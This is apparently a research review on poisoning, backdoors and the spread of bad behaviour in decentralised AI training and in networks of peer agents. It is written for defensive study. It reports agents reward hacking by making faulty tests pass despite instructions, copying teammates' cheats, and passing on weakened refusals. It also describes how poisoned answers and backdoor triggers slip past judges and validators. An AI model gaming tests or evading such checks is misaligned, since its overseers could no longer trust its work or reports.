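The two middle figures understate the damage somewhat. Some honest models learned that 2 and 2 make 3, which didn't count as a success. They also did markedly worse on questions that required this sum. In the programming task, many solutions loaded the outsider's library but never used it, and these didn't count either. One model tried to load a function that the library didn't contain. The library was harmless, but the owner of such a library could change it after the agents go into use.

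The malicious node's share of the answers mattered much more in the horizontal arrangement. At very low shares, the inserted phrase no longer spread, whereas the false equation in the vertical arrangement lost little of its effect. A malicious node in the vertical arrangement writes entire groups of answers, so its answers never compete with honest ones. A network that can agree on common questions is therefore harder for a small minority to poison, but agreeing requires an extra round of coordination.

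Withholding the true answers from the nodes didn't stop the attacks, because an attacker that can work out the right result can still send answers that earn the full reward.

### Do refusals suffer too?

These experiments used harmless stand-ins, and none measured refusals. Without an attacker, training on checkable tasks may not affect refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that such training improved reasoning without weakening safety. But this is not a general rule, since Shao and colleagues saw safe responses decline in models that practised on coding problems they had invented themselves.

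Refusals are clearly at risk when there is an attacker. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), training on a set with less than 2% poisoned questions left models with a trigger that sharply weakened their refusals. Without the trigger, their behaviour stayed close to normal. SAPO nodes share questions as well as answers, so a peer could pass on this kind of poison too.

### Why robust aggregation doesn't carry over

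Krum, the median and the clipping rules all compare lists of numbers. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a summary of the research, points out that such rules detect statistical outliers among gradients or weights, and that nodes that exchange text send neither.

If a node converts the texts into numbers and measures the distances between them, it may flag an honest solution as the outlier. Two honest solutions that use different methods may have hardly a sentence in common, while a malicious solution may differ from an honest one by a single phrase.

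A node also can't simply discard answers with unusual rewards. Blagoev and colleagues note that a model in early training needs its few lucky successes. If only one of four answers in a group is right, that outlier is the only one worth imitating. Filtering by reward also wouldn't single out a malicious answer, since it has the same reward as any other correct answer.

GRPO already limits how strongly a single answer can influence the model, but not what the model learns from it. In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), or about 3.3 for a group of 12. The attacks succeeded within that limit, much as a backdoor can fit within a limit on the distance between models.

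A node could still use a robust rule at a later stage, for example by computing a separate gradient from each peer's answers and merging those gradients with the median. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test this, and it would reintroduce the problem of differences between honest peers, because peers who send different questions produce different gradients.

They did test a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original, a common part of GRPO that they had otherwise left out. At both strengths they tried, it barely slowed the inserted phrase and made honest learning worse.

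### Checking how probable an answer is

The first defence relies on all nodes having the same model. Honest nodes generate text by choosing each token from the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. A receiving node can therefore run an incoming answer through its own copy of the model and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50. This check takes a single pass through the model, which is much less work than generating the answer.

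The check stopped the inserted phrase and the unwanted code. It missed the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =" even for a model that normally answers correctly. Once such an answer passes the check, training on it makes the false continuation even more likely. The check also couldn't stop the long answers, because the malicious node had obtained them from the same model as the other nodes.

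If nodes ran the same model and could reproduce one another's computations exactly, they could confirm that an answer came from that model. But agents that learn from their own work soon have different models, so an answer that is improbable under one agent's model may still come from an honest peer. Requiring identical models would give up one of the main advantages of sharing text, which is that it works between different models.

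### A judge that reads the answers

The second defence works with any mixture of models. A separate language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, criticises each answer in writing, then accepts or rejects it. The node sets the reward for a rejected answer to zero and leaves other rewards unchanged.

Rejecting the malicious answers trains the honest models to avoid the odd phrase. In the group of 12, if the judge rejects all three malicious answers and accepts the three correct honest ones, a quarter of the rewards are 1. Each malicious answer then has an advantage of −0.58, so the phrase's total advantage is −1.7 instead of 3.

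Blagoev and colleagues tested several judges on good solutions from the mathematics data set and on 100 malicious answers of each kind, each judged four times. The first three rows of the table show the share of answers each judge accepted.

| | 14B, written criticism | 14B, verdict only | 7B, written criticism | 32B, written criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with the false equation | 1.54% | 19.44% | 7.4% | 1.23% |
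| Answers with the inserted phrase | 3.75% | 86% | 38% | 37% |
| Good solutions | 74.75% | 95% | 83.2% | 96% |
| Honest accuracy needed to outweigh the phrase | 5% | 91% | 46% | 39% |

The last row is a rough calculation for the horizontal arrangement. The phrase keeps spreading as long as answers containing it earn a higher average reward than the rest. If the malicious answers all have the right result, their average reward is the share that the judge accepts. The honest average is the share of honest answers that are right, multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate for good solutions. With the 14B judge and written criticism, honest models need to get only about one answer in 20 right to stop the phrase from spreading (0.0375/0.7475 ≈ 0.05). With the 32B judge they need 39%, which a model that has just begun to learn the task may not reach.

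The larger judge was better at checking sums, but its written criticism often failed to mention the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models process the task but miss unrelated text. When the 14B judge was asked for a verdict without written criticism, it was nearly useless against the phrase.

The most reliable judge was also the strictest, and it rejected a quarter of the correct solutions. The researchers had excluded the few solutions in the data set that contained mistakes from this count. A wrongly rejected answer gets a reward of zero, so training pushes the model away from a correct solution.

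According to the paper, the 14B judge completely stopped the inserted phrase and the unwanted code during training, though Gensyn's summary says it didn't work for code. The false equation still spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. The vertical arrangement may explain the delay. When the judge rejects all 12 of a malicious node's answers to a question, every reward is zero and the honest models learn nothing from the group, not even to avoid the equation. If the judge accepts only one of the 12, that answer gets the maximum advantage of 3.3. At an acceptance rate of 1.54%, and if verdicts are independent, about 17% of groups of 12 malicious answers would contain at least one accepted answer.

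The judge didn't stop the needlessly long answers either. Their reasoning was sound, and nothing in them marked them as malicious. Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit suited to the task, which would have to leave room for problems that need long solutions.

None of the attackers in these experiments tried to get past a defence. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an attacker could add text designed to win the judge's approval. The acceptance rates in the table are therefore best read as rates for an attacker who doesn't know about the judge.

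### Nodes that judge with their own models

Running a second model of 14 billion parameters to judge answers is a considerable burden for a node that trains one a tenth of that size. Blagoev and colleagues therefore also tried using the nodes' own models as judges, but the false equation still spread. At first the models wrote mostly gibberish and seldom reached a verdict, and later they all answered "yes" to everything.

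Training rewarded the models for solving problems but never for judging answers correctly, and no node knew which answers were malicious. Accepting every answer also earns the most reward, since all the malicious ones have correct results. The independent judge avoids this problem because it stays frozen.

Scoring every token would be a better remedy, because a model could then learn from the correct arithmetic in a malicious answer without picking up the phrase. Gensyn lists this as future work. The paper expresses more doubt, because a judge that could score every token this way would already have to be very good at the task.

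### Traits that no reader can see

A judge can catch only what is visible in the text, but a model can pick up another model's trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase ordinary sentences. A second model trained on the paraphrases chose that animal up to 19 percentage points more often. This happened even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal, so reading them would not have revealed the trait.

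How much this threatens real networks is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the small adapters that many experiments train, and reports that it disappears when all of a model's parameters are trained. If so, nodes that use adapters to save memory would still be vulnerable.

A judge may also pass on its own traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented words, then had a judge with a hidden liking for one animal score them. The models saw no text from the judge. Of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, type of text and pair of animals, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's favourite. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and usually made no difference to the model's choices. But when Kim and Choi used judges that liked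 rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies appeared in the models' answers.

Kim and Choi's judges gave finely graded scores, which carry far more information than a yes or no, so the effect may be weaker or absent in the judge defence. If it does occur there, a network that relies on one judge would give all its honest nodes the same bias. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which is a reason to choose a judge unrelated to the models it judges.

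## When agents share records and messages: bad behaviour that spreads without retraining

When an agent reads a peer's message, the text enters its context, the material a model reads before it responds, and can change the agent's next action. This involves no training, so a judge that only screens bad answers out of a node's training data would not block a harmful message.

### Is copied behaviour value drift?

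*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) writes a change of this kind as

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

Here x is a request, y is the model's response or action, and c is its accumulated context (∅ means none). Suppose an agent follows a rule when given x alone but breaks it when c is added. A change in behaviour counts as value drift only if it lasts, so the natural test is to remove c. The agent has drifted if it still breaks the rule, but if it follows the rule again, the change was only context-borne.

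To apply the test, we have to decide what is part of the agent and what is part of its surroundings. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts a self-evolving agent's prompts and lasting memory as part of its state. On that view, a note in an agent's permanent memory is part of the agent, but a message it reads once isn't.

Bad behaviour that comes from a record shared by a whole team is harder to classify. One test is to move an agent to an unaffected team and put a fresh agent in its place. If the first agent recovers and the new one picks up the habit, the group has drifted even though no single agent has. That distinction hardly helps the group's users, and testing any one agent by itself would find nothing wrong.

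Behaviour changes that come from an agent's context can also be hard to reverse while that context remains. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a simulation in which an agent's instructions switched from maximising profit to minimising emissions while its earlier work remained in its context. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

### A test that no honest solution can pass

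*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most evidence on copying. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They were told not to bypass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. An agent that made the faulty test pass was cheating, a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' latest code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

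The rule against cheating plays the part of a safety constraint here. None of the experiments measured refusals of harmful requests.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round for teams of 4 and 16, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. Cheating could therefore start in a team without a malicious member.

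Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This difference may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that led one of them to cheat probably made the others more likely to cheat too. In another experiment, Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each agent saw, which avoids this difficulty.

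| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, though much of Luna's cheating was there to begin with. Luna also accounts for about 80% of the agents, so most of the detailed findings below are about that one model.

### Permission, or just a method?

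Agents may copy an accepted cheat because the team seems to tolerate it, or because it shows them how to pass a test that their own solutions keep failing. There is evidence for both. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The drop suggests that apparent tolerance matters, but most agents still copied the cheat despite the recorded penalty. In a different experiment, removing the labels only lowered copying from 81 to 74 of 84 agents.

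If the method matters this much, rejecting a cheat won't undo the harm of displaying it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission before other agents saw it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw one (34%) cheated. It is unclear how many of them were influenced by seeing the cheat, because Luna agents who saw no cheat still cheated at rates between 0% and 44%, depending on their instructions. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

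Honest agents could reduce cheating by warning the others. A chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. But the warning had to come before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled as accepted. A note in the record itself had almost no effect.

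### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating was 12% in that later round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

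Direct copying of the planted cheater accounts for at most 3 of the 11 percentage points in that first round, because it had six neighbours and 191 agents in each network were free to choose what to do. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who had an empty record. This suggests that seeing honest teammates fail also led agents to cheat, so some might still have cheated even if the network had expelled the original cheater at once.

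On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though a planted cheater was active in those networks too. Because cheating spread widely on one problem and not at all on the other, the experiment can't show how far it would usually spread.

### Which models copy, and on which tasks

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which an accepted cheat was in view. It was the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested, and other work ranks developers differently. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small coding models until they cheated and showed their code to other models. When shown code from the more infectious of two such models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51–85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 15–17% and OpenAI's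 GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. However, GPT-5.5 cheated in up to 30% of cases when its first attempt failed and it could try again with the error report.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat should become more common as agents learn from one another's code. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from the previous agents. Let θ₁ be the probability that it produces a passing cheat when exactly one of the k is a cheat, and u₀ the probability that it solves the task honestly when none is. The share of cheats among passing submissions is then multiplied at each step by about

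R = kθ₁ / u₀

If a small share x of the submissions are cheats, an agent sees one with probability about kx and passes it on with probability θ₁, while honest agents keep adding genuine solutions at rate u₀. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R = kθ₁/u₀ is 0.625 on a task that agents solve 80% of the time, so the cheat dies out. On a task they solve 20% of the time, R is 2.5 and the cheat spreads.

Cheating should therefore spread best on hard tasks, where there are few honest successes to dilute it. This fits what happened when the cheating source left and ordinary models went on copying from one another. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains, and in some with Gemini 3.1 Pro it increased as the justifications for it in the code comments became more persuasive. Vaid's problems are an extreme case, because no honest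 solution could pass.

### What survives a fresh start

The test for drift is to remove the context and see whether the behaviour persists. Vaid came close to running this test by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, a 7-point gap could easily be due to chance. So in these experiments, most of the change was carried by the context, and the agents had not drifted.

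However, notes sometimes preserve the habit. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer malicious requests after reading its own notes. Saved skills can also carry harm into new sessions. Whether this happens depends largely on what the agent writes down and where its software puts it.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied ideas that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all context except their files, so an idea survived only if the receiving agent wrote it into a file. Agents that wrote the idea into the file loaded into their instructions at every start infected the next agent 55% of the time. For agents that wrote it into any other file, the rate was 17%, mainly because they never brought the subject up again.

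By Lin and colleagues' definition, an agent that has rewritten its own standing instructions has changed, even though its weights haven't. Here the change was poisoning, because the researchers had optimised the original texts to spread. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. The same method failed to produce a text that spread on a local imitation of the Moltbook forum. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems fair.

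### If accepted work became training data

Everything described so far happened with fixed weights. Many networks would also train on the work they had accepted. Vaid calls it an open question whether training on accepted cheats would cause lasting misalignment. What follows is inference from how the training methods work.

GRPO rewards an answer for doing better than the rest of its group. Suppose twelve agents attempt a problem with a faulty test, and eleven answer honestly and fail while one cheats and passes. The cheating answer gets an advantage of 3.3 and each honest answer gets −0.30, so training pushes the model towards cheating and away from correct code. After enough of this training, an agent might cheat even without seeing the shared record, which would be value drift in the full sense, and clearing the record would no longer help. The habit would then also spread through merging,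 and robust aggregation would preserve it if most nodes had trained on the same shared record.

How serious this would be depends on how often tests are faulty. If 1% of tasks had a faulty test, and agents cheated on 90% of those and honestly solved half of the remaining tasks, cheats would make up about 1.8% of the accepted work. Nobody has measured whether that share would matter in a network of agents. Vaid cites earlier research which found that reward hacking learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks, so the damage may not be limited to tasks with faulty tests.

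### Agreement by scoring the neighbours

Agents that exchange text can't take a median of it, but they can judge it. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use this to adapt classical methods of robust agreement to language models. In their Self-Anchored Consensus, all agents answer the same question, and each scores its own answer between 0 and 1. They then repeat four steps:

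1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores the answers it receives, ignoring whatever confidence the senders express.
3. It looks at the answers that score below its own and drops the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a revised answer, or keeps the old one.

Suppose F is 1, an agent scores its own answer 0.7, and its neighbours' answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The agent drops the answer that scored 0.2 and uses the other three to revise its own.

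The method assumes that no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours, which here include honest agents too weak to answer correctly. It also requires the network to be (F + 1)-robust. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of nodes that don't overlap, at least one group contains a node with at least r neighbours outside its own group. If seven agents are all linked to each other, the smaller of two such groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside, so the graph is 4-robust and allows F = 3. A network of two large groups in which each node has only one link to the other group is at most 1-robust and allows no Byzantine neighbours. The condition ensures that after every agent has dropped F neighbours, information from at least one agent can still reach all the others.

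This guarantee can hold with three Byzantine agents in seven, above the one-third limit for robust gossip, because it is much weaker. It ensures only that an agent never keeps an answer that it scores lower than every reliable agent's answer. Lee and colleagues state this for all agents, but their proof works only for reliable ones. A weak agent that gives its own answer the lowest score drops none of its neighbours, however bad they are.

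In the main tests, seven agents (four strong, two weak and one adversarial) answered questions for six rounds. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a majority of the honest agents ended up with the right answer 73–75% of the time, depending on the network. With CP-WBFT, an earlier method, the figure was 47–50%. This lower score is unsurprising, because CP-WBFT relies on the confidence that agents report, and the adversary always reported full confidence.

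Comparing the strong agents' accuracy before and after they communicated is more informative. On MATH-500, it rose from 68% to about 71%. On a harder competition, with four strong GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries, it fell from 100% to 93%. With CP-WBFT, it fell to 10%, so the filtering clearly worked, but the strong agents would have done better still by ignoring everyone. The method also requires each agent to call its model 13 times instead of once.

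### When an agent's own judgement is the weak point

Self-Anchored Consensus can be no better than the agents' scoring. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain stuck in its error. The adversary in their tests submitted a weak model's answers and did not try to persuade the agents that scored them. The networks had only seven or nine agents, and all the questions had a definite right answer.

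The rule is less suited to safety constraints. Suppose the agents had to agree on whether to help with a harmful request. An agent that had drifted would presumably score its own compliance highly, rate its neighbours' refusals as unhelpful and drop those first. The rule, which protects good agents from bad neighbours, would then stop good neighbours from influencing the drifted agent. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows directly from step 3.

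Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests of agents' judgement. In one, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four peers, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In another, the evidence a group shared pointed to the wrong choice, and individual members knew the facts that would have corrected it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Making agents more sceptical would help in the first test but hurt in the second, because members would be less likely to believe a peer who knew something they didn't.

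Anthropic also found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. Shared mistakes are a problem for any method that assumes at most F bad neighbours, because a flaw in a shared base model may make all the neighbours bad at once.

### Rules that get lost on the way

A group can also break its constraints when none of its members has copied anything bad. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift, in which a rule loses its force as it passes through memory, delegation and messages. For example, someone tells an agent not to delete files outside one folder, a summary turns this into "clean up irrelevant files", and the next agent deletes the wrong ones. In another example, permission to read a file becomes permission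 to change it. Unlike value drift, constraint drift doesn't change the agents' dispositions. The agent that deleted the wrong files would have obeyed the rule if it had seen it. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes the simplest way an agent can miss a rule, which is that it receives a delegated task and sees only the instruction, not the original request.

Sun, Wang and colleagues measured such losses in 1,296 runs of simulated office tasks (*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, 2026). Each task included an obstacle to an action, such as a missing security approval for sending out a document. One agent reviewed the case and correctly identified the obstacle, the system produced a handoff such as a summary or plan, and another agent acted on that handoff.

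| Type of handoff | Obstacle lost its force | Forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States the obstacle directly | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortens the account over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Shortens it but keeps a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Often the handoff still mentioned the approval, but as a formality to complete later. The last column partly reflects the set-up, because the acting agent had instructions to trust the handoff and to proceed despite mere caveats. The tasks were also synthetic, with a short list of possible actions. The losses in the first column don't depend on the acting agent, and are more worrying for a peer-to-peer network, where a rule may pass through many handoffs. If each handoff independently had a 90% chance of preserving a rule, the rule would survive ten handoffs only about 35%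 of the time.

Checking only the final output can miss what agents pass to each other. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs of agent teams that handled private data. The data had leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs and into messages between agents in 68.8%. A filter on the final output reduced the first figure to 2.9% but did not change the second. Checking every message and memory entry as well reduced the share of runs with a leak in either place to 4.6%. Because these were recordings, the agents could not react to the missing data. A live team might have worked less well or found another way to pass it on.

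Sun and colleagues compared two remedies on the same 64 damaged handoffs, which had led to the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Telling the acting agent to check for authorisation reduced this to 1.6%, and restoring the full description of the obstacle reduced it to zero. The first remedy leaves the text as misleading as before, so another agent that reads the same handoff is safe only if it has the same instruction to check. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) mentions a related finding that shortening an agent's context tends to drop side constraints and that sending the constraints through a separate channel restores them.

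## Checking updates before accepting them: computation, usefulness, safety and identity

An agent can't check an update by reading a billion weights, the way it can reread a handoff to look for a missing authorisation, so it has to decide what to test before it accepts the update. It could test whether the sender carried out the agreed computation, whether the update makes the model better at its work, whether the model keeps its safety constraint afterwards, and whether the senders are separate parties. In each of these invented cases, the updates pass one test and fail the other three.

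| The only test passed | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Computation | One company runs ten nodes. Each carries out the agreed training exactly, on data that teach it nothing useful and weaken its refusals. |
| Usefulness | One company's ten nodes skip the training, copy a neighbour's good update and add a backdoor. The model still gets better at its work. |
| Safety | One company's ten nodes skip the training and send back the model they started with. Its refusals are intact, and nobody learns anything. |
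| Identity | Ten separate hospitals run the same faulty software, which leaves out half the training. Their models get worse at their work and refuse fewer harmful requests. |

### Finding the step where two trainers disagree

A node can check a neighbour's training by repeating it, but a node that could do this for all its neighbours would have little need for them. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more trainers, with the same starting weights, data and settings. If the trainers return the same result, the client accepts it. If two results differ, a referee, who can be the client, looks for the point where the computations diverged.

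1. Each trainer saves the model at regular checkpoints and sends the referee a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only if the data are identical. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ.
2. The trainers repeat only the stretch before that checkpoint, with checkpoints closer together, until the referee has found a single training step.
3. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. The trainers send hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first mismatch.
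4. If the trainers disagree about the inputs or about which operation comes next, the referee can settle it from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee carries out that one operation itself.

In an 8,000-step run with 20 checkpoints at each level, the disputed stretch shrinks to 400 steps, then 20, then one. The trainers repeat 420 steps, about 5% of the run. The referee uses about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

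The referee is guaranteed to accept an honest trainer's result as long as at least one trainer is honest. If none is, the client ends up with a wrong result, and there is no dispute if all the trainers return the same one.

Honest trainers' results must also match to the last bit, which ordinary hardware doesn't ensure. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, but to 101 if the two small numbers are added first. Different processors add in different orders, so Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order. With it, fine-tuning an adapter for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 126% longer. Two trainers together therefore use about 4.5 times the computing time of one ordinary fine-tuning run. A cryptographic proof of the computation takes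 far more, at least 10,000 times as much as the computation itself.

Verde suits jobs that a client can give to other trainers. It is harder to use for an agent that learns from its own work, because the other trainers and the referee would need the agent's data, and some data, such as a hospital's patient records, can't be shared that way. Verde also guarantees only that the job was run as specified, so it would catch a backdoor that a trainer added during the computation, but not one already present in the client's data.

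### Checking answers from strangers

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used volunteers' computers to help train a 32-billion-parameter model in mathematics and programming. The volunteers' machines wrote answers, and a trusted cluster trained the model on them with GRPO. A volunteer could save money by using a smaller model, choosing easy questions or stopping early. Trusted validators therefore ran several checks:

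- While it writes, the volunteer's machine records fingerprints of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares. This is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, and it tolerates small rounding differences between processors.
- A smaller model could write the text and the correct model could process it afterwards, so validators also look at how probable the correct model finds each token. Text from another model contains too many improbable ones.
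- An answer must either reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
- A formula based on the volunteer's address and the training step determines the questions, so nobody can pick easy ones.

If an answer file fails, the volunteer loses a deposit and their place in the pool. Validators need to inspect only a random sample. If they check one file in ten, a volunteer who cheats every time has about a 12% chance of submitting 20 files without being caught (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

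These checks are evidence that the correct model wrote the answer, but not that the answer is good to learn from. They wouldn't have stopped the needlessly long answers in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, because those came from the same model as the honest answers. They also need one agreed model to check against, which a group of agents with different weights doesn't have.

After training, the model scored 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 76.6%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues think this score fell because they trained the model only on mathematics and code. The drop is small, but it shows that a behaviour outside the training tasks can get worse even when every computation passes its checks.

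### How Gauntlet scores and pays

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that pays strangers for improving a language model. Contributors may use extra data or better settings, so a validator judges mainly what their updates do to the model. Each round works as follows:

1. Every contributor trains on text that includes a portion assigned to it alone, and uploads its update within a short time window.
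2. The validator runs quick checks on many contributors. It tests whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few of the contributor's parameters match the shared model.
3. For a few contributors chosen at random, the validator measures how much the update lowers the model's error on random text. If L is the error, θ the current parameters, Δ the update and β a small step size, the score is L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ).
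4. These scores vary a lot between rounds, so the validator only ranks the contributors it has just tested. It then adjusts their long-term ratings, much as chess ratings change after a game.
5. It repeats the measurement on the contributor's assigned text. An update should help more there than on random text if the contributor really trained on its portion. A running average μ moves towards +1 when it does and towards −1 when it doesn't. Each failed quick check multiplies μ by 0.75.
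6. The contributor's overall score is μ times its rating. The validator subtracts the lowest score in the group from everyone's score, squares the results and divides the pay in proportion.
7. The 15 contributors with the highest scores enter the merge with equal weight, and the others have no influence on the model.

Squaring each node's margin above the lowest score favours one strong node over several weak ones. Someone whose computers can run either one node that scores 10 above the lowest or ten nodes that each score 1 above it would earn 10² = 100 units with the single node and 10 × 1² = 10 with the ten. But ten nodes that all sent the same strong update would earn 1,000, so squaring helps only if the test on assigned text detects copies.

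With Gauntlet, anonymous contributors trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. The model did about as well as a conventionally trained one on three standard benchmarks, although the contributors may have trained it on more text.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour and that one bad update can do damage before its sender's score falls. Backdoors are an example of the first problem, because Gauntlet pays the sender of an update that lowers the error on ordinary text even if the update also plants a backdoor.

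The scoring also depends on everyone having the same model. In an earlier version the models could drift apart somewhat, so a poor score might mean either a bad update or a difference between the contributor's model and the validator's. A node that scored its neighbours this way in a gossip network would have the same problem, because the models there always differ.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could take part without approval. On average, 24.4 contributors sent updates in each round and 16.9 of those updates were merged. At most 20 could be merged per round, so validation failures and low scores must explain at least part of the gap, but the number of malicious contributors can't be determined from these averages.

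The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse on some other tests. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, describes it as standard for 2023 or 2024. Open participation evidently doesn't prevent useful training at this scale.

Both large projects still relied on central parts, and neither paper reports a safety or backdoor test.

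| | INTELLECT-2 | Covenant-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work done by outsiders | Writing answers | Training on text |
| Who checks it | Trusted validators | A validator, which also picks the contributors |
| How models or updates travel | Trusted relay servers | A commercial cloud service |
| Other central parts | Training, scheduling of tasks | Final fine-tuning |
| Published tests | Mathematics, code, science, following instructions | Mathematics, science, following instructions, general knowledge, common sense |

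Jaghouar and colleagues decided against letting volunteers pass the weights directly to one another because of the added complexity and security risks.

Control of Bittensor, the blockchain Gauntlet ran on, is also in dispute. Bittensor pays contributors in tokens. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that the company Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder and one of Gauntlet's designers, of keeping effective control of the network and suspending token payments to the company's projects. Steeves responded without addressing the accusations. If the accusations are accurate, one person could stop the payments that give contributors a reason to behave well.

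### A frozen reference model

A usefulness check like Gauntlet's could reward an update that weakens refusals, so safety needs its own test. Nodes could compare each new model with a frozen copy of the original. Each node can store its own copy and check the hash to confirm that it's the agreed version, so the group doesn't need a central copy. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nodes that train only adapters already have the original, because they can switch the adapter off.

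A node can use the reference during training by penalizing the new model more as its answers diverge from the original's. In INTELLECT-2, a heavier penalty delayed a collapse in training but also slowed learning. Blagoev and colleagues found that such a penalty barely slowed the spread of an unwanted phrase.

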